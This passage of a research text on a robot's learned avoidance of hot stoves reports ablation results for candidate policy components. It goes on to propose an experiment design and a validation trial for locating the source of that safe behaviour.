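| B | 7% | 85% | 89% |
| A and B | 45% | 80% | 88% |
| Random pair of the same size | 9% | 76% | 81% |
| C | 1% | 4% | 3% |

Removing A or B alone barely changes the harm rate, but removing both raises it by 40 points. The interaction is 45 − 8 − 7 + 5 = 35 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points if each figure comes from 200 runs. Removing the random pair damages the robot's work more and its safety much less, so general damage does not explain the result. Removing C gives the lowest harm rate only because the robot can barely act without it. Moving the stove would show whether A and B respond to the stove itself or to its usual position.

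Ten candidates give 10 single removals and 45 pairs. Adding 20 random single removals, 20 random pairs and the intact policy makes 96 conditions. Testing each condition in 200 kitchens, with and without the stove, takes 38,400 runs, less than a tenth of what Grant and colleagues ran. The experimenter can test intermediate doses only for removals that stand out, and should repeat those removals in new kitchens, because a few of the 55 are likely to look important by chance.

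A sensible first trial would use a policy whose avoidance has a known source. Engineers could teach a VLA to avoid hot stoves by training only a small set of added weights, as Han did to store goals in language models. Switching those weights off would restore the earlier policy exactly and show how much harm increases when the learned avoidance is removed completely. If ablating the candidate components raised harm by only a third as much, the search for them would have missed much of what keeps the robot away from the stove.
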